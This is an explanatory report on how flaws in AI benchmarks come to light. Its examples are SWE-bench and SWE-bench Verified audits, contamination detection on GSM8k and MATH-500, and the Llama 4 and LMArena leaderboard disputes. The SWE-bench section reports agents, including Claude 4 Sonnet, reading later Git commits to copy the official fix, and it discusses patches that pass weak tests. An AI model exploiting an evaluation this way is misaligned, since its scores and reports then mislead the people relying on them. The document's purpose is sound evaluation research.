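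At the end, the researchers would need to audit some of the artifacts themselves, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish an artifact without errors from one whose errors nobody had found. Two teams working separately could estimate how many errors both had missed. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it may have found about half of all errors, which would make 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy errors.

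Parts of such a study already exist. Longpre and colleagues published their download history by week, so anyone can see how attention to a model rises and fades. Muttakin's team chose its 100 replication packages at random and reported both successes and failures, which avoids the bias toward bad news. But that study measured which packages two determined people could get to run, so it could not show how many others had tried.

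### What silence is worth

Without such a study, nobody can reliably estimate $q$, the chance that somebody would find and report a serious error if one existed. We can still work out how much depends on $q$.

The earlier formula, $e(1-q)/(1-eq)$, divides the chance of an unreported serious error by the chance of hearing no complaint. As before, $e$ is the chance, before anyone looks, that there is a serious error.

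If 300 of 1,000 artifacts contain a serious error and outsiders report 10 percent of the errors, 30 artifacts receive complaints and 970 don't. Of those 970, 270 are faulty, or about 28 percent. That is close to the 30 percent among all 1,000, so a lack of complaints is almost no evidence that an artifact is sound. If outsiders report 90 percent of the errors, only 30 of the 730 artifacts without complaints are faulty, which is the 4 percent in the earlier example. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. All of these inputs are illustrative, not estimates for real artifacts.

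| Chance of a serious error at the start | After silence, if $q$ = 10% | After silence, if $q$ = 50% | After silence, if $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

Getting from 30 percent to below 5 percent takes a $q$ of about 88 percent, which is a high rate to expect from volunteers. One expert who would catch and report nine errors in ten is enough. So are 22 casual users who would each catch and report one in ten, provided that they look in different places. The chance that all 22 miss an error is then $0.9^{22}$, or about 10 percent. If all 22 run the same example from the instructions, they will catch few more errors than one user would. Raymond's argument about many eyes depends on this variety among users.

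Readers could judge artifacts better if examiners also published the checks that found no errors. In the earlier example, outsiders examine half of all artifacts and catch half of the errors in those, so the absence of a reported error lowers the chance of error only from 30 percent to 24 percent. If readers knew that someone had examined a particular artifact and found nothing, the chance would be 18 percent, and if they knew that nobody had looked, it would still be 30 percent. The 24 percent figure is an average over these two groups, which readers can't tell apart because examiners who found nothing didn't report it.

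The value of $q$ also varies between artifacts and grows with time. It is close to zero for every artifact on the day of release, and it stays there for a model that nobody downloads. Readers can sometimes estimate it from small signs. If users have reported a dozen minor faults in a dataset and its makers have fixed them, people are evidently examining it and would have had a fair chance of finding a serious error, though the minor faults may also mean that the makers were careless. If a dataset has no reports, it is more likely that nobody has opened it than that it is flawless.

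## SWE-bench: what outsiders found and how long it took

SWE-bench should be among the public benchmarks most likely to be examined by outsiders. Its makers released it in October 2023 with the gold patches, tests and scoring code, and later posted the patches and logs that many developers submitted to its public leaderboard. From August 2024, scores on a subset called SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. Outsiders found serious flaws, but the first large audit came ten months after SWE-bench's release. More problems were still coming to light in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset and urged other developers to stop too.

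### An audit that raised scores

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, an ability it treated as a possible danger. Its staff noticed that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, so the benchmark understated what models could do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's makers addressed this by having 93 Python programmers screen 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, chosen at random.

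Three of the programmers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major problem. This rule removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. Tests were unfair in 61.1 percent of tasks and issues were vague in 38.3 percent, with many tasks having both problems. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI picked 500 of them for Verified.

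One task in the original set began with a user's complaint that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored its "copy" setting. To pass the test, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had settled on in a discussion the AI system never saw.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

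OpenAI had set out to fix vague issues, unfair tests and unreliable computing environments, all of which lower scores. The programmers could mention in a comment box that a test was too easy to pass with a wrong solution, but they didn't rate tasks on this. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training, which screening couldn't undo. The announcement thanks Tao Lin for first pointing out many of the problems, so at least one person had noticed them before the audit.

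### Answers in the issue and tests that accept wrong patches

Two months later a team at York University in Toronto looked for flaws that raise scores. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the tasks resolved by SWE-agent running GPT-4, which led the leaderboard when they began. The published results listed 286 tasks as resolved, but the team confirmed only 251 of them from logs showing that all tests had passed. Three team members independently compared each of the 251 patches with the gold patch, then discussed their disagreements with the rest of the team.

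They attributed 82 of the successes (32.67 percent) to solution leakage, because the issue or its comments contained the answer. In one issue about SymPy, a mathematics library, the user had pasted in the code that fixed the problem. Another 78 patches (31.08 percent) had passed weak tests: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. That left 91 good patches, or 3.97 percent of the 2,294 tasks, compared with 12.47 percent on the leaderboard.

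The comparison is slightly unfair because the leaderboard figure counts all 286 tasks. The 251 confirmed passes amount to 10.9 percent. Of the 8.5 points the agent lost, 3.6 are therefore due to leakage, 3.4 to weak tests, and 1.5 to passes not confirmed in the logs.

In a master's thesis of the same name, Aleithan (2025) gives the corrected score as 4.58 percent, based on the same agent and 251 patches but with changed labels. Aleithan counts 84 leaks (57 full solutions and 27 hints) and 62 passes due to weak tests, which leaves 105 good patches across 2,294 tasks, instead of 91. Most of the change comes from the incorrect patches, which fell from 32 to 19. Whether a patch is wrong is partly a matter of judgment, and people who had already studied these patches closely changed their minds about at least 14 of them.

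Some of the remaining labels also look doubtful. Programmers who discussed the paper online found mistakes in two of its worked examples. In one, the task was to let users loop backwards through an ordered set in Django, a web framework. The gold patch reverses a Python dictionary and the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Both produce the same output in Python, but the York team wrote that the outputs were entirely different. In the other, the team faulted the agent for leaving out error handling that was already in the file and that the gold patch had only indented. Both examples reappear in the thesis.

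The online readers also objected that the York team assumed models saw the comments below an issue, which SWE-bench's makers don't allow leaderboard entries to use. Leaks that appear only in the comments therefore shouldn't have helped. The SymPy leak is genuine, since the code was in the issue itself.

A success can also be meaningful when the issue suggested a solution, since programmers often get bug reports with a proposed fix. Aleithan tested how much the leaks mattered by deleting the leaked answers and hints from 64 tasks that another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, had solved. The agent still solved 39 of them. If the same share held for SWE-agent, it would still solve about 51 of its 84 tasks with leaks, and its score would be about 6.8 percent. This figure is rough, but it is probably a better estimate of SWE-agent's ability than either 3.97 or 12.47 percent.

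Verified had the same problems. Of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent passed, Aleithan and colleagues attributed 37 to leaked solutions and 25 to weak tests. They also collected 548 newer tasks and removed those with leaked solutions, but about two-thirds of the passes on the new set still looked wrong. The new tests, like the original ones, came from pull requests. Programmers usually write such tests to confirm one particular fix and have no reason to anticipate all the wrong fixes an AI system might submit.

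### Running more tests

SWE-bench's harness also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed and skips the project's other tests, so an agent can break something elsewhere in the program and still pass. Anyone who read the scoring code could have noticed this in 2023. In March 2025, Wang, Pradel and Liu measured the effect in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* by running all the available test files on three agents' passing patches from Verified. On average, 7.8 percent of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

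They then looked for wrong patches that would pass even the full set of tests. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behavior for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. In one SymPy task, the program wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so the program then accepted coordinates that were actually imaginary.

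An issue can often be fixed in several ways, so a patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and were certain that 22 of them (28.6 percent) were wrong. From this and the failures on the full tests, they estimated that about 11 percent of passing patches were incorrect and that this inflated scores by 6.2 points, according to their abstract, or 6.4, according to their introduction. Their correction is much smaller than the York team's, partly because it leaves out leakage and counts only patches they were certain were wrong.

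In *UTBoost*, presented at a conference in July 2025, Yu, Zhu and colleagues also had a language model write extra tests. When the agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results, two authors decided whether the original tests were at fault. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another subset. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removed the horizontal and vertical values only together, so a patch that crashed when just one was missing could pass.

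The team also found faults in the parser, the part of the harness that reads the test log to determine which tests passed. If a Django test's name and result were on different lines, the parser could record part of the test's description as its name. The parser had introduced errors into the lists of expected test results for 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Together, the extra tests and a repaired parser exposed 345 patches that the harness had wrongly passed, 169 of them on Verified. They also changed the rank of about a quarter of the entries on Verified's leaderboard. Using a model to write the tests cost $1.60 per task, or about $800 for 500 tasks.

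Many weak tests still remained. A year later, two of the UTBoost researchers returned to the problem with other colleagues in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model invent plausible wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of Verified's 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of 11,041 patches that the old ones had accepted, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 percent to 62.2 percent, moving it from first place to fifth. The team says it strengthened 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost, which implies that it credited UTBoost with 10. UTBoost's own count for Verified was 26, which makes the ratio about 10 to 1.

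Added tests can also reject valid solutions. If a language model bases a test on the gold patch, the test may require a detail that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's raters had found this problem in many of the original tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues included a step to prevent it. They also classified 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, with fairly good agreement on the labels. Still, the 19.8 percent probably includes some patches that a sensible programmer would accept.

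For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the original projects reviewed patches for 95 of the tasks in Verified, including human-written gold patches for comparison. They would have rejected many of the AI patches that passed the tests. Maintainers sometimes reject working code because of its style, so not every rejection indicates an error, but the rejections are a reason not to read a score of 80 percent as 80 percent of the work done.

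### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

None of these audits could show whether a model had worked out a correct patch or remembered it. In June 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Microsoft tried to find out by giving models only a project's name and the text of an issue, then asking which file needed changing (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, 2025). A model that had never seen the project would have to guess from any clues in the issue.

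OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 percent of the tasks in Verified. The researchers then tried 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, whose code had probably also been in the training data. The best result on those tasks was 53 percent. Because some users mention the file in their report, the researchers also calculated accuracy without the issues that contained a file path or an import statement.

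The gap suggests that the models had memorized something, but it's harder to say what. A model trained on a lot of Django code can legitimately use that training to find Django's login functions when it works on a new bug. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared Verified with other tasks from the original SWE-bench, which come from the same 12 projects. The ten models scored between 60 and 76 percent on Verified and between 57 and 71 percent on the other tasks. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that models had seen the more popular tasks more often. But OpenAI had selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess.

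In December a secondary school student in Ontario and two researchers from the University of Waterloo reported a much larger gap in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025). They asked Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 to name every file that each task's fix had changed. The models did this for 65 and 63 percent of the tasks in Verified, but for only 12 percent of those in BeetleBox, another collection of bugs from popular projects. On two batches of recent tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, the models scored between 8 and 19 percent.

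Part of this fivefold gap probably comes from the scoring rule. When the models needed to name only one of the correct files, they scored 71 to 73 percent on Verified and 43 to 45 percent on BeetleBox. If BeetleBox's fixes tend to involve more files, naming all of them is harder even for a model with no memory of either benchmark. The smaller gap still points to memorization and is similar to the one Liang and colleagues found. Neither team could say how many points of a model's score came from memory, because finding the right file is only the first step in a repair.

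### The fix was still in the repository

Some agents could look up the fix instead of remembering it. Git, the program that tracks changes to a project, stores its history as a series of saved changes called commits. SWE-bench's setup script downloaded the project with its full history, returned the files to their state before the fix, and deleted the link to the copy on GitHub, but it left the later commits on disk. An agent could use Git to list every commit, find the one that fixed the bug, and copy it.

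About two months before anyone reported an agent looking at later commits in a task's Git history, an engineer at Epoch AI saw that it could happen. The engineer was trying to shrink SWE-bench's Docker images (the ready-made computing environments for its tasks) and found that the Git history took up much of the space. The resulting blog post explained in a short aside that a model might reach later commits through version tags, which mark each release. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem yet, and left the history in because Epoch's images were supposed to match the originals.

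In September 2025, users reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were looking ahead to later versions of the code for fixes. In one trajectory, a model working on an old version of the testing tool pytest wrote that later versions had fixed the bug, then began applying the same fix. Claude 4 Sonnet was among the models that had looked ahead.

Members of the SWE-bench team called the flaw an ordinary bug. They had mistakenly believed that their script hid the later history. They had read many trajectories without seeing the trick, and thought it had surfaced late because only recent models had started to use it. The trajectories were public, but readers had to download them in bulk from cloud storage. The team released new images without the later commits and began work on a website for browsing and searching the trajectories.

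One team member said the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. This may be right, but the claim was based on what the team had called a quick preliminary search, and the team had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

The new images did not help people who had already downloaded the old ones. Around the start of 2026, the developer IQuestLab announced that its coding model had scored 81.4 percent on Verified, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2 percent. IQuestLab had published its trajectories, and online readers soon found that the model had looked up future commits. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the company had used outdated images. It reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2 percent, just below Claude's. The flaw had been public for about four months. In its own runs, Epoch AI now deletes all history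 after the date of the issue and cuts off network access, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### OpenAI audits its own selection

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. It published the results on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

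OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected for review the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

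In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they allowed only one way of writing the solution. One task was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide because they checked things that weren't in the issue. For example, a programmer had fixed three SymPy bugs in one pull request, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. Another 5.1 percent of the tasks had assorted faults.

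The 59.4 percent is the share of audited tasks that were broken, 82 of 138. Those 82 are 16 percent of all 500 tasks in Verified. For flaws that lower scores, 16 percent is probably close to the rate for the whole set, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed. A task with an unfair test would very likely be among them, and the tasks that o3 solved every time can't have had impossible tests. That rate is still higher than the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Epoch had estimated earlier. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

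The audit could reveal little about flaws that raise scores. If a test accepts wrong patches, o3 would usually have passed it, so OpenAI would have left the task out of the sample. The York team, Wang's team and the two groups led by Yu examined patches that passed, so they could not find tests that no correct solution could pass.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6 percent without inside knowledge, and the best score was already 80.9. OpenAI had reason to suspect such knowledge because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't call for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

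To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the gold patch and the tests, and up to 15 turns to vary its questions and draw out details. One model judged how much each answer revealed. Another checked the strongest cases to ensure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

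All three models had memorized at least some of the material. From a fragment of an issue, GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition a programmer had added to Django's login code. Claude named the right file and function for a fix to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini's result is the most convincing because GPT-5 gave it only the task's identification number, and Gemini replied with details of the issue and the corrected line of code.

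OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use the probe to correct the scores. The probe does show that models from three competing companies were contaminated. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, as a stopgap.

### What heavy use brought to light

The delays below start from October 2023, when SWE-bench came out, or from August 2024 for flaws in SWE-bench Verified and in the Docker environments that OpenAI announced with it. Contamination is left out because it grows with each new model that trains on the tasks, so it has no clear starting date.

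| Flaw | Effect on scores | Who documented it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague issues and unfair tests | Lowers | OpenAI, August 2024 | 10 months |
| Solutions in the issue text | Raises | Aleithan and colleagues, October 2024 | 12 months |
| Tests that accept wrong patches | Raises | Aleithan and colleagues, October 2024 | 12 months |
| Developers' tests that the harness never ran | Raises | Wang and colleagues, March 2025 | 17 months |
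| Misread test logs | Raises | Yu and colleagues, July 2025 | 21 months |
| Later commits left in the environment | Raises | Users on GitHub, September 2025 | 13 months |
| Unfair tests that remained in Verified | Lowers | OpenAI, February 2026 | 18 months |

People using SWE-bench readily found faults that stopped their work. Most of the public problem reports listed in Ecosyste.ms' *princeton-nlp/SWE-bench issues and pull requests* describe environments that wouldn't build or evaluations that froze. Developers often skipped the tasks that gave them trouble. According to Epoch, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

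A few users noticed more problems. In 2024 one reported that the gold patch for a SymPy task didn't fix the problem. According to Ecosyste.ms, another pointed out early in 2025 that some test names in Verified were incomplete, which may have been a symptom of the parser faults that UTBoost documented months later. Each user had found a single symptom, and it took a systematic audit to find out how many tasks had the same fault.

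When a wrong patch passes, by contrast, nobody gets an error message. The agent's developer sees a higher score and has little reason to inspect the patch. Raymond's law is little help with bugs that benefit users. Academics found most of the flaws that raise scores by deliberately looking for them. They could do this because SWE-bench's maintainers had published the agents' patches and logs as well as the tasks. UTBoost had to leave out agents whose developers had not released their patches, so those agents' scores went unchecked.

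The delays also understate how long it took to learn how large a problem was. The York team's paper showed in October 2024 that some tests were too weak. UTBoost found 26 tasks in Verified with that flaw in 2025, and two members of the UTBoost team, working with new colleagues, found 251 in 2026. The tasks hadn't changed, but the later team had a better method and patches from 30 stronger agents to try it on.

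These findings don't provide a corrected score for any current model. Wang's team estimated that weak tests raised the scores of three agents from early 2025 by about six points, while the top five agents in SWE-ABS lost 14.6 points on average. Unfair tests may lower models' scores by up to 16 points, though a model that has memorized the answers may regain some of those points.

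## How outsiders detect training on the test

Outsiders can read every question in a public benchmark but can rarely read a model's training data, so they have to infer from the model's behavior whether it trained on the questions. A model that recites a long test question almost certainly trained on it, but a failure to recite it proves little. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that the truthful answer is often "unknown" for models whose weights are not public.

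Even developers, who have the training data, can miss contamination. They commonly delete training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but this filter misses rephrased questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. People also quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) gives as a reason why developers struggle to keep them out of training data.

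### A new test that matches the old one

GSM8k is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were solving more than 95 percent of them. To test models on problems they could not have seen, Zhang, Da and colleagues built a similar set called GSM1k at Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers. They describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

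Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality audit. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8k's, which left 1,205.

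The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the team tested that too. Nineteen people who saw four GSM8k problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 of the new ones. Two older models trained on data from before GSM8k was published did about equally well on both sets.

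Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without relying on memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

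A matched test measures how far a score overstates a model's ability. It can't rule out contamination, because a strong model could have memorized all of GSM8k and still solve new problems just as well.

### Finishing a truncated problem

Someone who has never seen a question usually can't complete it word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this to test whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had already seen MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems. They gave the models only the first part of each problem, then counted how often the continuation reproduced the rest exactly and how often it contained the right answer.

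In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening words of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, which concerns perfect powers and the number 2²⁴, and solved it correctly. Given the same words, Meta's Llama 3.1 made up a different question, about divisors.

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60 percent of the text.

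| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0 percent on LiveMathBench. The two AIME rows are especially convincing because they come from the same American competition a year apart, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before the 2025 contest.

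The method needs a baseline for lucky guesses, because the last few words of a mathematics problem are often predictable. When the team showed 80 percent of each problem, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed 3, although neither model could have seen them before. A completion rate of 15 percent would therefore be suspicious with 60 percent of the text showing, but not with 80 percent.

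A high completion rate shows that the text was in the training data, but not how it got there. Competition problems circulate on many websites, so Alibaba may not have trained on the benchmark deliberately. A low rate is harder to interpret. Qwen could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems, even though they had been public since 2022. Either most of them weren't in its training data, or Qwen trained on them without memorizing the wording.

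The contamination had already misled other researchers. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, then repeated the training on long arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. On those problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. This is probably much of the explanation, but the arithmetic problems differed from competition problems in more than being new, and the team also used a different reward formula for them. New competition problems would have made a cleaner comparison.

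### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have trained on a bug report written after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps collecting programming tasks from GitHub. Like SWE-bench, it filters tasks by running tests before and after each fix. It also records each task's date, so the leaderboard can flag any score that includes tasks older than the model. The researchers run every model themselves, five times, with the same harness.

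Release dates are a cautious substitute for training cutoffs, which usually come months earlier. A flagged score may be perfectly clean.

The team compared scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1's score fell noticeably, from 31.1 to 26.7 percent. This is weak evidence of contamination, because the published percentages imply that the two batches had only about 117 and 105 tasks, and a difference of four points could easily be chance. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in mid-April, so most tasks in both batches were older than the model.

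The differences from SWE-bench Verified were much larger. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7 percent on Verified and 21.3 percent on SWE-rebench's March and April tasks. But people had screened Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, while SWE-rebench relies on automatic screening. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve as written, which would lower every model's score.

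Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of this problem. DeepSeek's March version beat its December version by 4.5 points on Verified but scored 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. If the March version were better at repairing software in general, it should have improved on both. The pattern fits contamination or tuning to Verified, though about 105 new tasks are too few to be sure.

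### Recalling the exact wording

Outsiders can also ask a model to recite test material, as OpenAI did when it probed three companies' models for SWE-bench answers. If they can see the probability the model gives each word, they can instead measure how well it predicts the test's text, using the same kind of loss that OpenAI published for its own code. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before.

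Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8k and found that models that predicted its wording better also tended to have larger drops on GSM1k. The rank correlation was only 0.36. For example, Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but predicted the wording rather poorly. The team suspects that its training exposed it to GSM8k's chains of reasoning but not the problems. The Llemma models predicted the text well but had almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data, which contained a few GSM8k problems, but these evidently hadn't helped.

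*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, notes that later training with reinforcement learning from human feedback can also erase the patterns in probabilities that detectors look for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the main kinds of detectors and concludes that none covers every type of contamination. It recommends that an audit also report how often its detector raises false alarms. Readers can estimate that rate for truncation from the AIME 2025 problems.

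### When a score falls from 80 to 70 percent

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on an old public test and 70 percent on a new one. Contamination would explain the gap, but so would several other things.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. If the observed gap is 10 points and each test has 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so there may be no true gap. With 1,000 questions per test, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation.

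The new test may also be harder. Outsiders can check this by giving both tests to a model of similar ability that can't have seen either, such as one that predates the old test. If its score falls from 78 percent on the old test to 69 percent on the new one, the new test is harder, and that explains all but one point of the original gap. If it scores 78 percent on both, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Several such models would be better than one, and human solvers are a useful check when no such model is good enough.

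Even a real gap between scores on equally hard tests doesn't prove that the old test was in the training data. The developer may have trained on similar problems, or made several versions of the model and kept the one that did best on the old test. Truncation helps separate these explanations from memorization. Suppose the model can complete 200 of the 1,000 old questions word for word, and answers 98 percent of those correctly but only 75.5 percent of the other 800. Leaving out the 200 reduces the gap from 10 points to 5.5, so memorization seems to account for nearly half of it, unless the clean models also do better on those 200 questions.

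For the remainder, an outsider could change the names and numbers in the old questions while keeping the reasoning the same. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing these changes before scoring anything. If the score drops to 70 percent on the altered questions, the model was relying on something specific to the originals. If it stays at 80, the new test probably differs from the old one in some way nobody has noticed.

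### The two accusations against Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which quickly took second place on LMArena. On this site, also known as Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Critics accused Meta of entering a special version of the model and of training on benchmark questions, and the evidence for the first accusation is far better.

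Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick on LMArena that differed from the one it released, and disclosed this in fine print. Researchers noticed within days, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, told The Verge that he had been impressed by the ranking and regretted not reading the small print. LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. It changed its policies, added the public version of the model, and released more than 2,000 votes with the models' answers for public review, according to Willison (2025). The public version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

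The claim about training on tests reportedly began with a post on a Chinese website by someone who said they had resigned from Meta. According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into Maverick's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and said the model's quality was uneven because software still needed stabilizing.

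Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview, in which LeCun criticized the company's management at length. He had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remarks support the accusation about special versions, but they don't show that Meta trained on test questions.

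Maverick scored 16.0 percent on Verified and 12.2 percent on the newer SWE-rebench tasks, a smaller drop than DeepSeek's in both absolute and relative terms. This is weak evidence in Meta's favor, and only for one benchmark. Because Meta published Maverick's weights, outsiders could run truncation tests on other benchmarks. A high completion rate would undermine Meta's denial, but a low one would not settle the question.

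### Private testing of many versions

Soon after the Llama 4 dispute, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release, and that Google had tested ten. The team found these variants by collecting about 5,800 of the site's head-to-head comparisons between January and March. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and said the study grew out of their suspicion that the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

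Testing many variants and publishing the best is not contamination. No test questions need to enter the training data, so a truncation test would find nothing. The score still misleads, partly because the winner was probably lucky. For $N$ variants with measured ratings $\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N$, where chance gives each rating some error, the expected value of the highest exceeds that of a typical one:

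$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

To show this on the real site, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their ratings was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher rating benefits from noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would, on average, be rated about 20 points too high.

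LMArena had a better reply about the size and duration of the effect. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink as new votes arrived. It also objected that the study's simulation used an arbitrary spread of ability among variants. The study reports that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

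The two sides were partly measuring different things. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not the effect of real differences between variants. If one of the 27 is chattier and voters like that, it will keep its lead. LMArena considers it good that developers can find their best model this way. Singh and colleagues reply that developers are finding the model that best suits the Arena, which may be no better at anything else.

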